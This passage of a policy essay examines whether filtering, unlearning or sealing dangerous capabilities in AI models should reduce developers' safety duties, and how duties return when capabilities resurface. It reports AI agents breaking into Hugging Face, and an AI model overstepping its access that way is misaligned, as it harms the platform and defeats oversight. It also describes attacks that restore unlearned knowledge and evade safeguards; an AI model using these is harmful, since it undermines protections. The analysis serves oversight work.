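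OpenAI published no results for an unfiltered gpt-oss, so it is hard to tell how much the filter contributed. The model may have stayed below High in biology mainly because it was weaker than o3 overall. That is almost certainly why it stayed below High in cybersecurity, where filtering out biology content would not have helped. The release is a good precedent for testing an open-weight model after hostile fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence that removing a capability can justify lighter duties.

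O'Brien and colleagues criticised OpenAI's study for omitting the number of examples and steps in its attacks. OpenAI had asked outside experts to review its method before the release, which partly answers the objection. A company may have good reasons to keep its harmful training tasks private, but disclosing the number of steps would help an attacker very little.

The comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's earlier decision that o3 was below High. It also reflects the fine-tuning methods of 2025, but anyone who downloaded gpt-oss can use later methods as they appear.

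### Restricting users instead of removing the capability

Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly controlled who can use the dangerous capabilities of their strongest 2026 models. Neither company's arrangement removes anything from the weights. Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra widely but limits its strongest cyber functions to selected users.

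Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company give trusted users a version of a model with reduced safeguards if vetting, monitoring and other controls provided equivalent assurance. Anthropic now lists classifier exemptions for trusted users among its ASL-3 protections. The model remains above the capability threshold for all users, and only the safeguards vary.

Astra shows which duties remain when a company restricts access. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints and monitoring of the model's tool use among the new restrictions. Encryption protects checkpoints from theft, so it is just as necessary when the company limits what customers can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions by the model itself. A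 version of Astra that truly could not hack would need far fewer of these protections, but it would probably also be worse at programming.

Restricted access is therefore the more realistic choice for hacking, while removal is a serious alternative for weapons biology. A company could also combine the two. Version 2.2 listed switching to a less capable model in one subject as a stopgap for a model whose safeguards were not ready. A filtered model might then answer questions about virology while the main model handled everything else.

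### Developers judge their own models

The company policies share a weakness with SB 1047's exemption in that developers judge their own models. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the company's thresholds.

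Anthropic has added some outside scrutiny. Reviewers with no financial interest in the company must examine a Risk Report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but a claim that a model has lost its knowledge of biological weapons would not trigger one automatically. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. At least 200 employees also see each full report and can raise concerns. This makes a careless claim harder to hide, but it does not replace an independent test.

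Developers acting in good faith can also test their models inadequately. Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 account of where the company had fallen short in the policy's first year. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. The same lapse would be more serious when testing whether a capability has been removed, because a weak test makes the capability appear to be gone, which is the result the developer wants.

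A more encouraging example came in February 2026, when Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to do for a model above the threshold. A developer unsure whether a removed capability is gone could likewise keep fulfilling the duty until it is sure.

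Most companies have weaker internal checks than Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

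Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. This is a particular problem for removed capabilities, because without a stated limit an outsider cannot judge whether removal has reduced the risk enough. The scores are based on written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

### When the policy changes and the model does not

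A company can also reduce its duties by revising the policy that sets them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' policies. For each significant change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn what had changed and in which direction.

The companies had published accounts of eight of the twelve policy revisions, and those eight contained 392 significant changes. For 252 of these changes (64%), the account gave neither the direction nor the substance of the change. It mentioned the general topic in 134 of those cases and gave no indication at all in the other 118. Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to identify such changes more often than improvements (70%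 versus 52%).

Some policy changes affect how anyone would judge a removed capability. In its threshold for AI research, Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The company later dropped the figure but described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement. OpenAI replaced a commitment to enable outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and did not list this among the twelve items in its changelog.

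Anthropic made 86 significant changes to its policy between versions 2.2 and 3.0, and did not identify 58 of them in its account of the update. Between versions 2.2 and 3.4, it also removed the instruction to test models without safeguards. The changelog describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation, so someone who read only the changelog would not learn that the instruction had been removed.

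Zhu's figures call for some caution because Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and the other coders were all Claude models. Two of the models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. They agreed with Zhu much more on whether the company had mentioned the change at all, so the 30% that went unmentioned is more reliable than the 64% figure. Zhu does not claim that companies hid the changes deliberately.

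The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that Constantin reported in August could bring more such changes. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and it published a separate document relating its practices to the new laws. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a materially changed framework with a justification, but it does not require a list of the changes. A company that filtered its training data and loosened a threshold in the same month could attribute its lighter safeguards to the filter, and outsiders would have to compare the two versions of the framework to find that the threshold had also changed.

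## Which duties can be reduced and which should stay

A developer whose model falls below a capability threshold may avoid a whole group of duties at once, including some that have little to do with the missing capability. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers to adapt, lists data filtering as a way to help keep a model below the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. If the model crosses that threshold, the developer must protect the weights from most attackers, check the identity of users who want advanced help in these subjects, monitor for misuse, train the model to refuse dangerous requests and block harmful answers. The developer must also show that thousands of hours of testing turned up no universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets past the safeguards.

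A classifier stops users from getting dangerous answers, while weight security stops thieves from taking the model. If a developer removes a capability from the public version but keeps a copy that still has it, the classifier may no longer be needed, but the copy still has to be protected from theft. A regulator therefore has to decide on each duty separately.

### The duties compared

No regulator or company seems to have published a comparison like this one. The table's verdicts are inferred from the experiments on removal and sealing. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also supports the verdicts on weight security and incident reporting. The example is a model without knowledge of biological weapons. The second column assumes that outside testers tried hard to restore that knowledge but recovered little of it, and that no full version of the model exists. The company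 hosts the model in every column except the last.

| Duty | Filtered | Unlearned | Sealed in a module and switched off | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers for the removed subject | Relax for ordinary questions; keep for supplied documents, search tools and fine-tuning data | Keep | Relax only where the company can confirm that the module is off | Users can leave them out, so the model must be safe without them |
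| User vetting | Drop, except for access to sensitive documents or fine-tuning | Keep for the original model and for fine-tuning | Keep for everyone who gets the module | Impossible after release |
| Weight security | Lower to what the other capabilities require | Keep | Keep | Pointless for the public copy; keep for any private full version |
| Repeat evaluation | Lighter for this subject | Keep | Keep, and test the switch | Test fully before release and retest as attacks improve |
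| Monitoring | Lighter for this subject | Keep | Keep, especially for approved users | Watch for altered copies |
| Incident reporting | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Documentation | Keep, and add the evidence of removal | Keep | Keep, and add access records | Keep, and add the evidence of removal |

### Classifiers and vetting

Classifiers that block questions about the removed subject are the best safeguards to relax. If a hosted model was trained on filtered data and has withstood attacks, the classifier mostly blocks answers that the model could not give. It can also wrongly block questions, such as ones about vaccines, that the filtered model may still be able to answer.

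Safety duties should be reduced only for what the model answers from memory. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well once testers put the missing facts in the prompt, so a classifier is still useful when someone pastes in research papers, connects a search engine or submits data for fine-tuning. Similarly, under METR's template, a company may send chemical and biological requests from unvetted users to a less capable model, but it may have to vet users whose prompts or fine-tuning data could substantially raise that model's ability. The Frontier Model Forum also advises developers to combine data filtering with other safeguards.

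A model that has undergone unlearning still needs its classifiers, because the dangerous knowledge is probably still in the weights and a new prompt may reach it. No prompt can switch on a sealed module, so a classifier adds little when the module is off. But if a wrong setting exposed the capability to everyone, the classifier might be the only safeguard left. The company should keep the classifier until it can confirm, for each request, that the module is off.

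Vetting controls who gets a capability, so it has no purpose if removal leaves nobody able to get it. Sealing makes vetting more important, because an approved user receives the whole capability. Neither vetting nor sealing works with open weights, and METR's template rules out open release for any model above the weapons threshold.

### Weight security

Under the EU code, a developer must protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. The full version must therefore stay protected, even if the public version is harmless. The same should apply to an unfiltered model that the developer trained only to measure its filter's effect.

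If no full version of the model exists, a thief gains less, so the developer could argue for weaker security. That argument would rarely succeed for a frontier model. METR's template sets the same level of protection, enough to stop most malicious attackers, at its thresholds for weapons, hacking and AI research. A model that drops below the weapons threshold but is still above the hacking or AI research threshold therefore needs as much protection as before.

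A thief could restore an unlearned model's knowledge with a little fine-tuning, so the unlearned model should get the same protection as the original. Publishing it would end the security duty under the EU code, but would also let anyone download it and restore the knowledge.

### Evaluation and monitoring

The EU code always requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer that filters out weapons biology must still assess the first risk, but the assessment can be lighter. If the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" on that risk, the developer can skip outside evaluation before release. After release, it also does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version or to the version with the fewest safeguards.

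This could save a lot of work, because the code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 working days for most risks. Developers must still update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months. The code waives this requirement only for models that qualify as similarly safe on every identified risk, so removing one capability would not be enough.

A reasonable compromise for a filtered model would be to repeat a short test regularly and a relearning attack whenever the developer changes the model or its tools. An unlearned model needs the full tests each time, because a better attack may expose knowledge that earlier testers missed.

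Developers monitor a model to catch people misusing its known capabilities and to find capabilities that nobody expected. Removing a dangerous capability, if it works, leaves less misuse to find in that subject, but it makes the search for unexpected capabilities more important, because that search may reveal that the removal failed. METR's template keeps this search even for models that qualify for lighter treatment. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it, but can still watch public forums and software repositories for copies in which someone has restored the capability. The code gives both kinds of monitoring as examples.

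### Incident reports and records

A developer has to report an incident regardless of what its tests predicted. The code's lighter terms for similarly safe models do not extend to these reports. The developer has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the weights), and ten days for a death. This duty takes little work if nothing goes wrong. If a supposedly incapable model contributes to a biological attack, the report may be the first good evidence that removing the capability did not work.

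Developers should have to document more when their other duties are reduced. A regulator that allows a developer to drop a classifier needs a record of what the developer removed, how testers attacked the model and how large their budget was. The code requires developers to justify a claim of "similarly safe or safer" status in the report they send to the EU's AI Office, but excuses them from publishing a summary of that report. This exemption saves very little work and makes it harder for independent researchers to notice a weak claim.

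### Duties that concern other hazards

Removing one kind of knowledge from a model does not justify relaxing duties that guard against other dangers. METR's template has a separate set of duties for models that could sabotage their developer's work. These duties include limiting what an AI agent may access, monitoring its reasoning and requiring human oversight of high-stakes decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The danger came from what the agents could do with computers, so removing their knowledge of weapons would not have made oversight less necessary.

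Some safeguards cover several hazards. A company might use one system to monitor all of an agent's actions for hacking, sabotage and weapons work. After removing the agent's weapons knowledge, the company could turn off the check for weapons work but would still need the system to detect hacking and sabotage.

### The case for lighter duties

The simplest argument for reducing duties is proportionality. Under the EU code, scrutiny and the detail in reports should match the risk, and a developer need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. A safeguard against something a model cannot do uses money and staff that could go towards a danger it does pose.

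The effect on users, such as a student whose harmless question about viruses gets blocked, is a better argument for reducing duties than the cost to developers. In a statement collected under *AI Act Documents*, people who drafted the code's safety chapter explained that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Companies of that kind can usually afford a redundant classifier.

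Lighter duties would also reward developers for dealing with a hazard at its source. If a company has the same duties whether or not it filters its data, it pays for the filter and accepts a less useful model for no regulatory benefit. The EU code encourages this trade to some extent by recognising alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers already balance safeguards against one another, so a model with better refusal training might need fewer access restrictions.

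It is hard to predict what filtering training data will achieve. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the link between training data and the abilities it produces as an unsolved research problem. The paper gives this as a reason to doubt that developers can rank safeguards by their expected effect, as safety engineers in other fields do. A regulator can avoid relying on such predictions by basing any reduction in duties on a model's test results rather than on the developer's decision to filter.

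The third benefit is wider access. Roland and colleagues describe a dilemma: releasing a model with dual-use knowledge risks misuse, but withholding it gives up the benefits. They propose giving each user only the capabilities their work requires, a long-standing principle in computer security. If company policy forbids the open release of models above a capability threshold, removing the capability may be the only way to publish the model.

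Mistakes also do the most damage when a model is released openly. The protein researchers estimate that someone could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for under $100, so it is hard to justify releasing a powerful model on the basis of filtering alone. Relaxing a classifier on a hosted model is a much safer first step because the company can restore it.

### Removal aimed at passing the test

If a low test score reduces developers' duties, they have a reason to target the score itself. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that unlearning benchmarks already encourage this. Some benchmarks define the knowledge to remove only through their test questions, so researchers may fit their methods to those questions. They examined 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used one set of questions the model should fail and another it should still answer. Several papers relied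 on the WMDP benchmark alone, even though its creators had warned that doing so could give "a false sense of model safety".

A developer can cause this without cheating, just by trying many settings and keeping the one with the best published scores. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, show what such a choice can hide. For several of the models they tested, they chose the settings that lowered the WMDP score most while doing the least damage on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. They then measured the highest WMDP score that any of three prompt attacks could produce, as well as performance on 100 safe questions about subjects close to the hazardous ones.

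The table gives some of their biology results. OrthoGrad is an unlearning method designed to avoid weight changes that would interfere with harmless knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | After the best prompt attack | General knowledge | Safe neighbouring biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 69% | Not tested | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, OrthoGrad | 27% | 62% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 25% | 28% | 40% | 26% |
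| Zephyr-7B, original | 66% | Not tested | 59% | 98% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 32% | 36% | 58% | 47% |

The OrthoGrad model does well on the two standard scores. Its answers on hazardous biology are close to guessing, and it has lost only six points of general knowledge. But one attack brought back most of the hazardous knowledge, and the model now fails most of the safe questions.

Diamant and colleagues present RMU as the much more robust method. On Llama, though, the RMU model also fell to about chance on safe biology and lost a third of its general knowledge score. Part of its robustness may come from this damage, since a model that can no longer answer biology questions has little for an attacker to recover. On Zephyr, the general score fell by about one point while the score on safe neighbouring biology fell by 51, so a general test can miss large losses in related subjects.

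An AI model wrote the safe questions. Only AI models, including that one, checked the biology questions, while a human expert also reviewed the cybersecurity set. The original Llama model answered all 100 biology questions correctly, which suggests that they were easier than intended or gave away their answers. These weaknesses make the exact size of the losses uncertain, but they do not explain why the same models did so much worse after unlearning.

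A regulator can make it harder for developers to tune a model just to pass the test. The tester can keep some questions secret, include questions on safe neighbouring subjects, and choose the attacks after the developer has finished the model. Thaker and colleagues would prefer methods with mathematical guarantees, but they acknowledge that existing ones are largely impractical for large language models.

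### Other objections and possible replies

Critics can also object that the tests are too weak to support any reduction. No model has passed the hardest test, which combines fine-tuning with supplied documents. One reply is that company policies already depend on similar tests. A developer that places an ordinary model below a capability threshold does so because testers failed to draw out a dangerous ability, and few people would demand full safeguards for every such model. The comparison is imperfect because an unlearned model once had the dangerous knowledge, which an ordinary weak model may never have had.

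The evidence required can also depend on how people will use the model. The attack that restored the OrthoGrad model's score needed access to the weights, while the two attacks that used only conversation left it at 25%. A regulator might therefore accept weaker evidence for a hosted model, but only with care, because a conversational attack raised the score from 27% to 54% when the team tested ELM, another unlearning method, on Zephyr.

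Removal also takes knowledge away from people who would use it well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that unlearning can make a model substantially safer but limits some beneficial uses. If regulators offered a large enough reward for removal, companies might remove more than safety requires, because they would save money while doctors and researchers bore much of the loss. The EU code asks developers to look for methods that reduce biological risk without unduly limiting useful biomedical abilities. To apply this, a regulator could require the model's test scores on neighbouring subjects with every request for lighter duties. Companies should also be free to keep the knowledge and accept the full duties. Sealing could preserve access for specialists, but Roland and colleagues concede that heavily overlapping capabilities may be impossible to separate.

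Developers' incentive to exaggerate what they have removed is harder to address. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, limiting a model's capabilities can conflict with a company's commercial goals. A developer therefore gains most from a removal that satisfies the regulator but changes the product as little as possible. In practice, such a removal may be shallow. Requiring the developer to prove its case would help, as would reducing one duty at a time so that a false claim does less damage. Independent testing is the best protection, so it should be the last duty a regulator reduces. The EU code does nearly the opposite. Outside evaluation is one of the main duties it waives when a developer judges its own model similarly safe.

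## How capabilities return and full duties are restored

A regulator that relaxes a duty relies on tests of one model on one date. Later, customers fine-tune the model, the developer connects new tools to it, and researchers invent new attacks. Any of these can bring back a capability that was absent in the tests. Full duties can then return (reversion) only if someone notices and reports the change, and the restored duties protect people only if the developer still has safeguards to put back.

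### The ways back

| Way back | Models most at risk | Likely first signal |
|---|---|---|
| Users fine-tune the model | Unlearned models and all open-weight models | A higher score when the developer tests a customer's version, or an altered copy in a public repository |
| A search tool or pasted papers supply the missing facts | Filtered models, and sealed models with the module off | A higher score when testers turn the tools on |
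| The model works out the facts from harmless knowledge | The most capable models, whatever the removal method | Good answers to multi-step problems despite poor recall of the facts |
| The developer trains the model further | Any model still in development | A higher score than the previous version on the same private test |
| Someone steals a sealed module or a full version | Any model whose developer kept one | Unusual access to the servers that hold it |
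| Someone switches a module on by mistake | Sealed models on shared servers | Module activity in accounts without approval |
| A tester finds a better way to draw out the ability | Unlearned models above all | A higher score from unchanged weights |

Cloud and colleagues suggested watching a module's activity. Most of the other signals are inferences from how each capability would return, and several appear only if the developer keeps testing.

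Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) also note in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that fine-tuning on harmless text can revive unlearned knowledge. A company that only screened its customers' files for dangerous material would therefore miss some of the danger and would have to test the fine-tuned model as well.

A model that reasons its way back to a capability is harder to catch. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a single fact, from a capability, which combines knowledge from different fields. A model might rebuild a method of attacking software from basic programming concepts. They also suggest that a model without one route to a dangerous chemical might find another. These are arguments, not experimental results, but they are a reason to expect trouble when a developer reuses an old filter for a stronger model. A quiz on isolated facts would not show whether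 a model can do this, so testers also need problems that take several steps to solve.

Barez and colleagues also warn that a model might gradually regain a lost capability as it continues to operate, and that most tests cover only the period just after unlearning. But ordinary use does not change a model's weights, so a gradual return would require further training or a store of notes and documents that the model can consult.

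The developer's own updates can cause a sudden change. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied how a company might lose control of the AI coding agents it uses internally. They point out that a new model can replace an old one overnight while the monitoring is still designed for the old one. The same could happen to a filtered chatbot if its developer trains the next version on text written by a model that still has the capability. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents rather than observing a company, so they identify hazards to check for but do not show that these occur.

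Better elicitation is the only route in the table that leaves the model, its tools and its settings unchanged. A rule that restores duties only after someone modifies the model would therefore not cover it.

### SB 1047's protection for honest errors

California's SB 1047 had a clause for developers who claimed the limited duty exemption by mistake. Under the Legislature's June 2024 text, a developer that made this error in good faith counted as compliant if it reported the error to the Frontier Model Division within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties.

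The 30 days ran from the end of training, not from the discovery of the error. The clause also appeared among the rules for exemptions that developers claimed before training. It suited a developer that had forecast a weak model, trained it and found within a month that it was stronger than expected, but it did little for one whose model regained a capability a year later. A developer that waited until after training to test for the exemption could have up to 90 days to certify its claim, and the period for reporting an error might end before then.

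Under the bill, an exemption was unreasonable and gave no protection if the developer had overlooked weaknesses that were foreseeable at release. The bill relied on this rule to handle later discoveries, so an exemption could remain reasonable even if researchers invented a new attack after release that made the model dangerous. Arguably, the exemption ended once the developer could no longer give reasonable assurance that the capability was absent, since the definition required that assurance. But the bill set no procedure or deadline for ending it on that ground.

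The bill required developers to re-evaluate capabilities and safeguards periodically. The Senate Judiciary Committee described this as a continuing responsibility in its analysis of the March version, and the wording seems to include exempt models. Exempt developers still had to report unauthorised use of a hazardous capability, but not theft of the weights, although reporting theft would have given an earlier warning.

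The exemption also conflicted with the good-faith clause. An exempt developer no longer had to be able to shut down every copy of the model under its control, but the clause protected the developer only if it stopped operating the model. This is a practical reason to keep the shutdown duty for any model that gets lighter treatment.

### Renewed notification in the EU

The European Commission's guidelines deal more directly with changes after an exemption. If the Commission accepts a developer's argument that a model presents no systemic risk, its decision will require the developer to notify it again in either of two situations:

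- there is a substantial change in the facts behind the decision, or the developer learns that there will be one;
- it emerges that the developer's information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

The developer must then supply all the relevant information, and the Commission may turn its acceptance into a rejection.

Together, these grounds could cover most of the ways a capability might return. The Commission advises developers to describe the tools they expect a model to use, so adding a search engine the developer had not mentioned could be a substantial change. The developer would have to notify the Commission once it knew the change was coming, which could be before the tool reached customers. A new attack that exposed old knowledge could show that the original information was incorrect, even if the weights had not changed.

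The guidelines set no deadline for this second notification, although a developer must make the first within two weeks. They also don't make clear when the full duties resume. If the Commission rejects an argument at the outset, the duties apply from the moment the model met the legal condition. After a reversal, the guidelines say only that the model "becomes" one with systemic risk, which suggests that the duties start with the new decision. On that reading, a developer could lawfully go without the extra safeguards while the Commission considered the case.

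The Commission can designate a model as presenting systemic risk without waiting for the developer, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. The duties then start when the developer learns of the decision. An outside researcher who restored a lost capability could therefore help bring the model back under the rules by alerting the panel or the Commission, but this depends on someone doing the research.

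### Weakened strains of dangerous microbes

American rules on dangerous microbes have a simpler way to restore duties. The government regulates "select agents and toxins", including the Ebola and smallpox viruses, because they could pose a severe threat to public health. The regulation, published online as eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins*, lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services exclude a weakened strain that does not pose such a threat.

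A laboratory must ask for the exclusion in writing and supply scientific evidence. The exclusion takes effect only when the Secretary notifies the laboratory, and the government publishes it. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, a weakened strain is excluded only if the programme has reviewed that particular strain. The programme's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* includes, for example, anthrax strains that lack both of the plasmids (small loops of DNA) that make the bacteria virulent. The programme excluded these strains in February 2003 based on published studies.

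If anyone manipulates an excluded strain in a way that restores or enhances its virulence, the regulation applies to the resulting agent without a new government decision. The original strain stays excluded, so other laboratories can go on using it.

| Rule | What ends the lighter treatment | Who has to act | When full duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (June 2024 text, never law) | A good-faith error, or an exemption that was unreasonable when the developer released the model | The developer reports the error and stops the model | Before the developer operates the model again; throughout, if the exemption was unreasonable |
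| EU guidelines | A substantial change in the facts, or seriously flawed information | The developer notifies the Commission, which may reverse its decision | Apparently from the reversal |
| Select agent rules | Any manipulation that restores or enhances virulence | No new decision needed | As soon as the restored agent exists |

An automatic rule of this kind would work well for fine-tuning on a company's own service. If one customer's version regained a capability, the full duties could apply to that version while other customers kept using the original. The rule would work less well when improved elicitation reveals a capability, because the select agent clause applies only after someone manipulates the agent. AI rules would also need something like the EU's provision for incorrect information.

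The comparison is weaker for open-weight models. A laboratory needs a physical sample and the skill to alter it, while anyone can copy a model's weights and rent a chip to fine-tune them. The select agent rules apply to whoever holds the restored strain, but under the EU guidelines, someone who restores a model's capability with a little fine-tuning would probably not take on the original developer's duties. Lawmakers could change that, but enforcing the change would still require finding the person who restored the capability.

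Under the regulation, a laboratory that has killed a dangerous microbe is exempt only if a test confirms that the microbe is no longer viable. The laboratory may check its method on a substitute strain, but it must also check any strains known to be more resistant to the method. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from assuming that a removal method works on a large model because it worked on a small one.

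An exclusion also leaves some duties in place. *Notification of Exclusion*, an archived government notice from 2008, warns laboratories to keep handling excluded strains under appropriate safety conditions and adds that separate guidelines may still apply to recombinant DNA research.

### How long the gap can last

The period without adequate safeguards has three parts:

gap = time to notice + time to decide + time to rebuild

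Suppose a company retests its model every 180 days. A capability that returns at a random time will go unnoticed for 90 days on average, even if the test never misses it. If the regulator then takes 30 days to decide whether to restore full duties and the company takes 60 days to rebuild its safeguards, the safeguards will be back about 180 days after the capability returns, on average. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a quick decision helps little if nobody has tested the model for months.

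A developer with lighter duties has little reason to check whether a dangerous capability has returned. A retest costs money, and the developer loses its exemption if the test finds the capability and gains nothing if it doesn't. The EU rules make this worse, because an exempt developer no longer has to evaluate its model under Article 55, and its duty to notify the Commission again depends partly on what it knows. Fear of liability or a scandal may still persuade a careful company to test. SB 1047's fines would have been a modest incentive. The bill capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or about $10 million for a model that just met its $100 million cost threshold.

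It may be unclear who inside a company can order a reduction in a model's use. Carlucci and colleagues assembled a description of a typical developer's controls from published safety policies and laws. Their description included someone with the power to expand a model's use, but nobody with the power to reduce it. The public documents also did not identify who could pause or restrict a model, or who had to report incidents. Companies may have settled these matters privately, but if they have not, a warning could pass between departments while the model stays online.

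Rebuilding takes longest if the company has dismantled the safeguard. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this can happen without anyone deciding to take more risk, as staff remove monitoring rules that have not caught anything real and grant more exceptions to permissions. If a model knew no weapons biology, its classifier for that subject would be an obvious candidate for removal, because nearly everything it flagged would be a false alarm. When the capability returned, the company might have an old classifier that it had never tested on the current model, and the people who built it might have moved to other work.

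When a capability returns, the model may not reliably refuse hazardous requests. Barez and colleagues argue that removing knowledge can create blind spots, because a model may need some understanding of a danger to recognise it. A filtered model with a new search tool might therefore fail to notice that a request is hazardous. Rathi and Radford provide some evidence against this worry, since their small token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model did.

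### A hosted model that gains a search engine

Suppose a company hosts a chatbot trained on data without weapons biology, and the European Commission has exempted the model. An exemption is unlikely for a frontier model, but assuming one makes the procedure easier to follow. The company has switched off its biology classifier. In March, the company connects the chatbot to a search engine for scientific papers. In May, an outside researcher shows that the chatbot can now use those papers to give dangerous help. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had the same weakness when testers supplied the missing text.

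The company should disconnect the search engine for biology questions as soon as it confirms the result, without waiting for the Commission. This fits the rule Carlucci and colleagues derive, that when a model outgrows its safeguards, the developer should strengthen them or restrict the model to what they can handle. Restricting the model is usually faster.

The company must also notify the Commission, and probably should have done so before March if its original application did not mention the search engine. Its position would have been weaker under SB 1047. The 30-day period for honest errors would probably have ended. The bill also expressly required developers to consider what a model could do with added tools, so overlooking the search engine might well have made the exemption unreasonable.

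The company then has to choose a lasting remedy. It could restore the classifier and reconnect the search engine, or leave biology papers out of the search results. Unlearning would not help much, because the model gets the missing facts from the papers, not from its weights. Even when old knowledge has resurfaced in the weights, Barez and colleagues warn against relying on repeated unlearning, because each round starts with a model that the last one damaged.

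Some of the harm falls on customers. A vaccine laboratory that has built its work around the search feature might lose it overnight. The company could limit the disruption by vetting the laboratory and restoring its access first, but only if it still has a vetting system. The more customers depend on a feature, the more pressure the company will feel to dispute the researcher's result or delay its response.

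### An open-weight model that cannot come back

Now suppose a company publishes the weights of a similar filtered model that also has an exemption. Nine months later, someone fine-tunes a copy on a private collection of papers and posts the result online. The company may notice if it watches public repositories. If the person keeps the copy private, there may be no sign of the change until someone uses the copy.

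The company should tell the Commission, particularly if its exemption rested on a claim that restoring the capability would be difficult. It can ask the hosting site to remove the altered copy and withdraw its own download. The Commission may go further and recall the model; artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists recalls among the enforcement actions available from August 2026. A recall could stop the company from supplying the model, but it would not erase copies on other people's machines.

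SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown reflected this limit. It covered only copies controlled by the developer or by a company running a large computing cluster. It excluded models obtained under a standard licence without individual approval or negotiation, as most open-weight models are. A court could have ordered a developer to delete a model, but only after certain kinds of harm or in response to an imminent threat to public safety.

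Restoring the full duties would therefore do little for this model. The company can still report what happened, warn other developers that the removal method failed, and avoid releasing a successor with the same weakness. Governments would have to rely more on defences outside the model, such as screening DNA orders.

### Shortening the gap

Keeping safeguards on standby would shorten the time needed to rebuild them. A company with a filtered model could stop its biology classifier from blocking answers but keep running it on a sample of conversations. The classifier would no longer block users' harmless questions, and staff would have to keep it working with each new version of the model. The logs might also give an early sign that the capability had returned. The company would still pay for staff and some computing, and it would have to read some users' conversations to look for a danger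 that may not be there.

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers give an auditor confidential figures on how much activity they monitor, how quickly they act on alerts, and how many exceptions to their controls exist and how old those are. They do not propose standby safeguards for exempt models, but these figures would help a regulator check such safeguards. The regulator could add a drill in which the company has to switch the classifier back on within a set time.

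Regular retesting has more support in existing proposals. SB 1047 called for periodic re-evaluation, and the California Assembly committee that proposed dropping the exemption also proposed third-party audits from 2028. The EU code of practice requires reports on the most capable models at least every six months, though not on exempt ones. A fixed timetable alone is a weak safeguard, because a developer might give a model a search engine the day after a test. A new tool, a new version or a newly published attack should also trigger a retest. Developers could fairly object to repeating a long assessment when nothing has changed, but using a short private test instead would remove most of the burden.

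Retesting works better if developers are not punished for reporting what they find. SB 1047's good-faith clause was a sensible start, and a future law could improve it by starting the 30-day period when the developer discovers the problem. The clause should protect only developers that had tested on schedule, so that a company could not ignore the problem for years and then claim an honest mistake.

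Restoring duties in steps would make developers and regulators less reluctant to act. Barez and colleagues observe that privacy law treats deletion as complete or absent, while real unlearning comes in degrees. An all-or-nothing safety exemption is similarly flawed because a regulator with mildly worrying evidence must either ignore it or impose every duty. Under a graduated rule, the regulator could first require the company to disconnect a tool, then restore the classifier, and then resume outside testing and stronger security. A developer might try to stay on the lowest step for too long, so the rule should specify in advance which test results trigger the next step.

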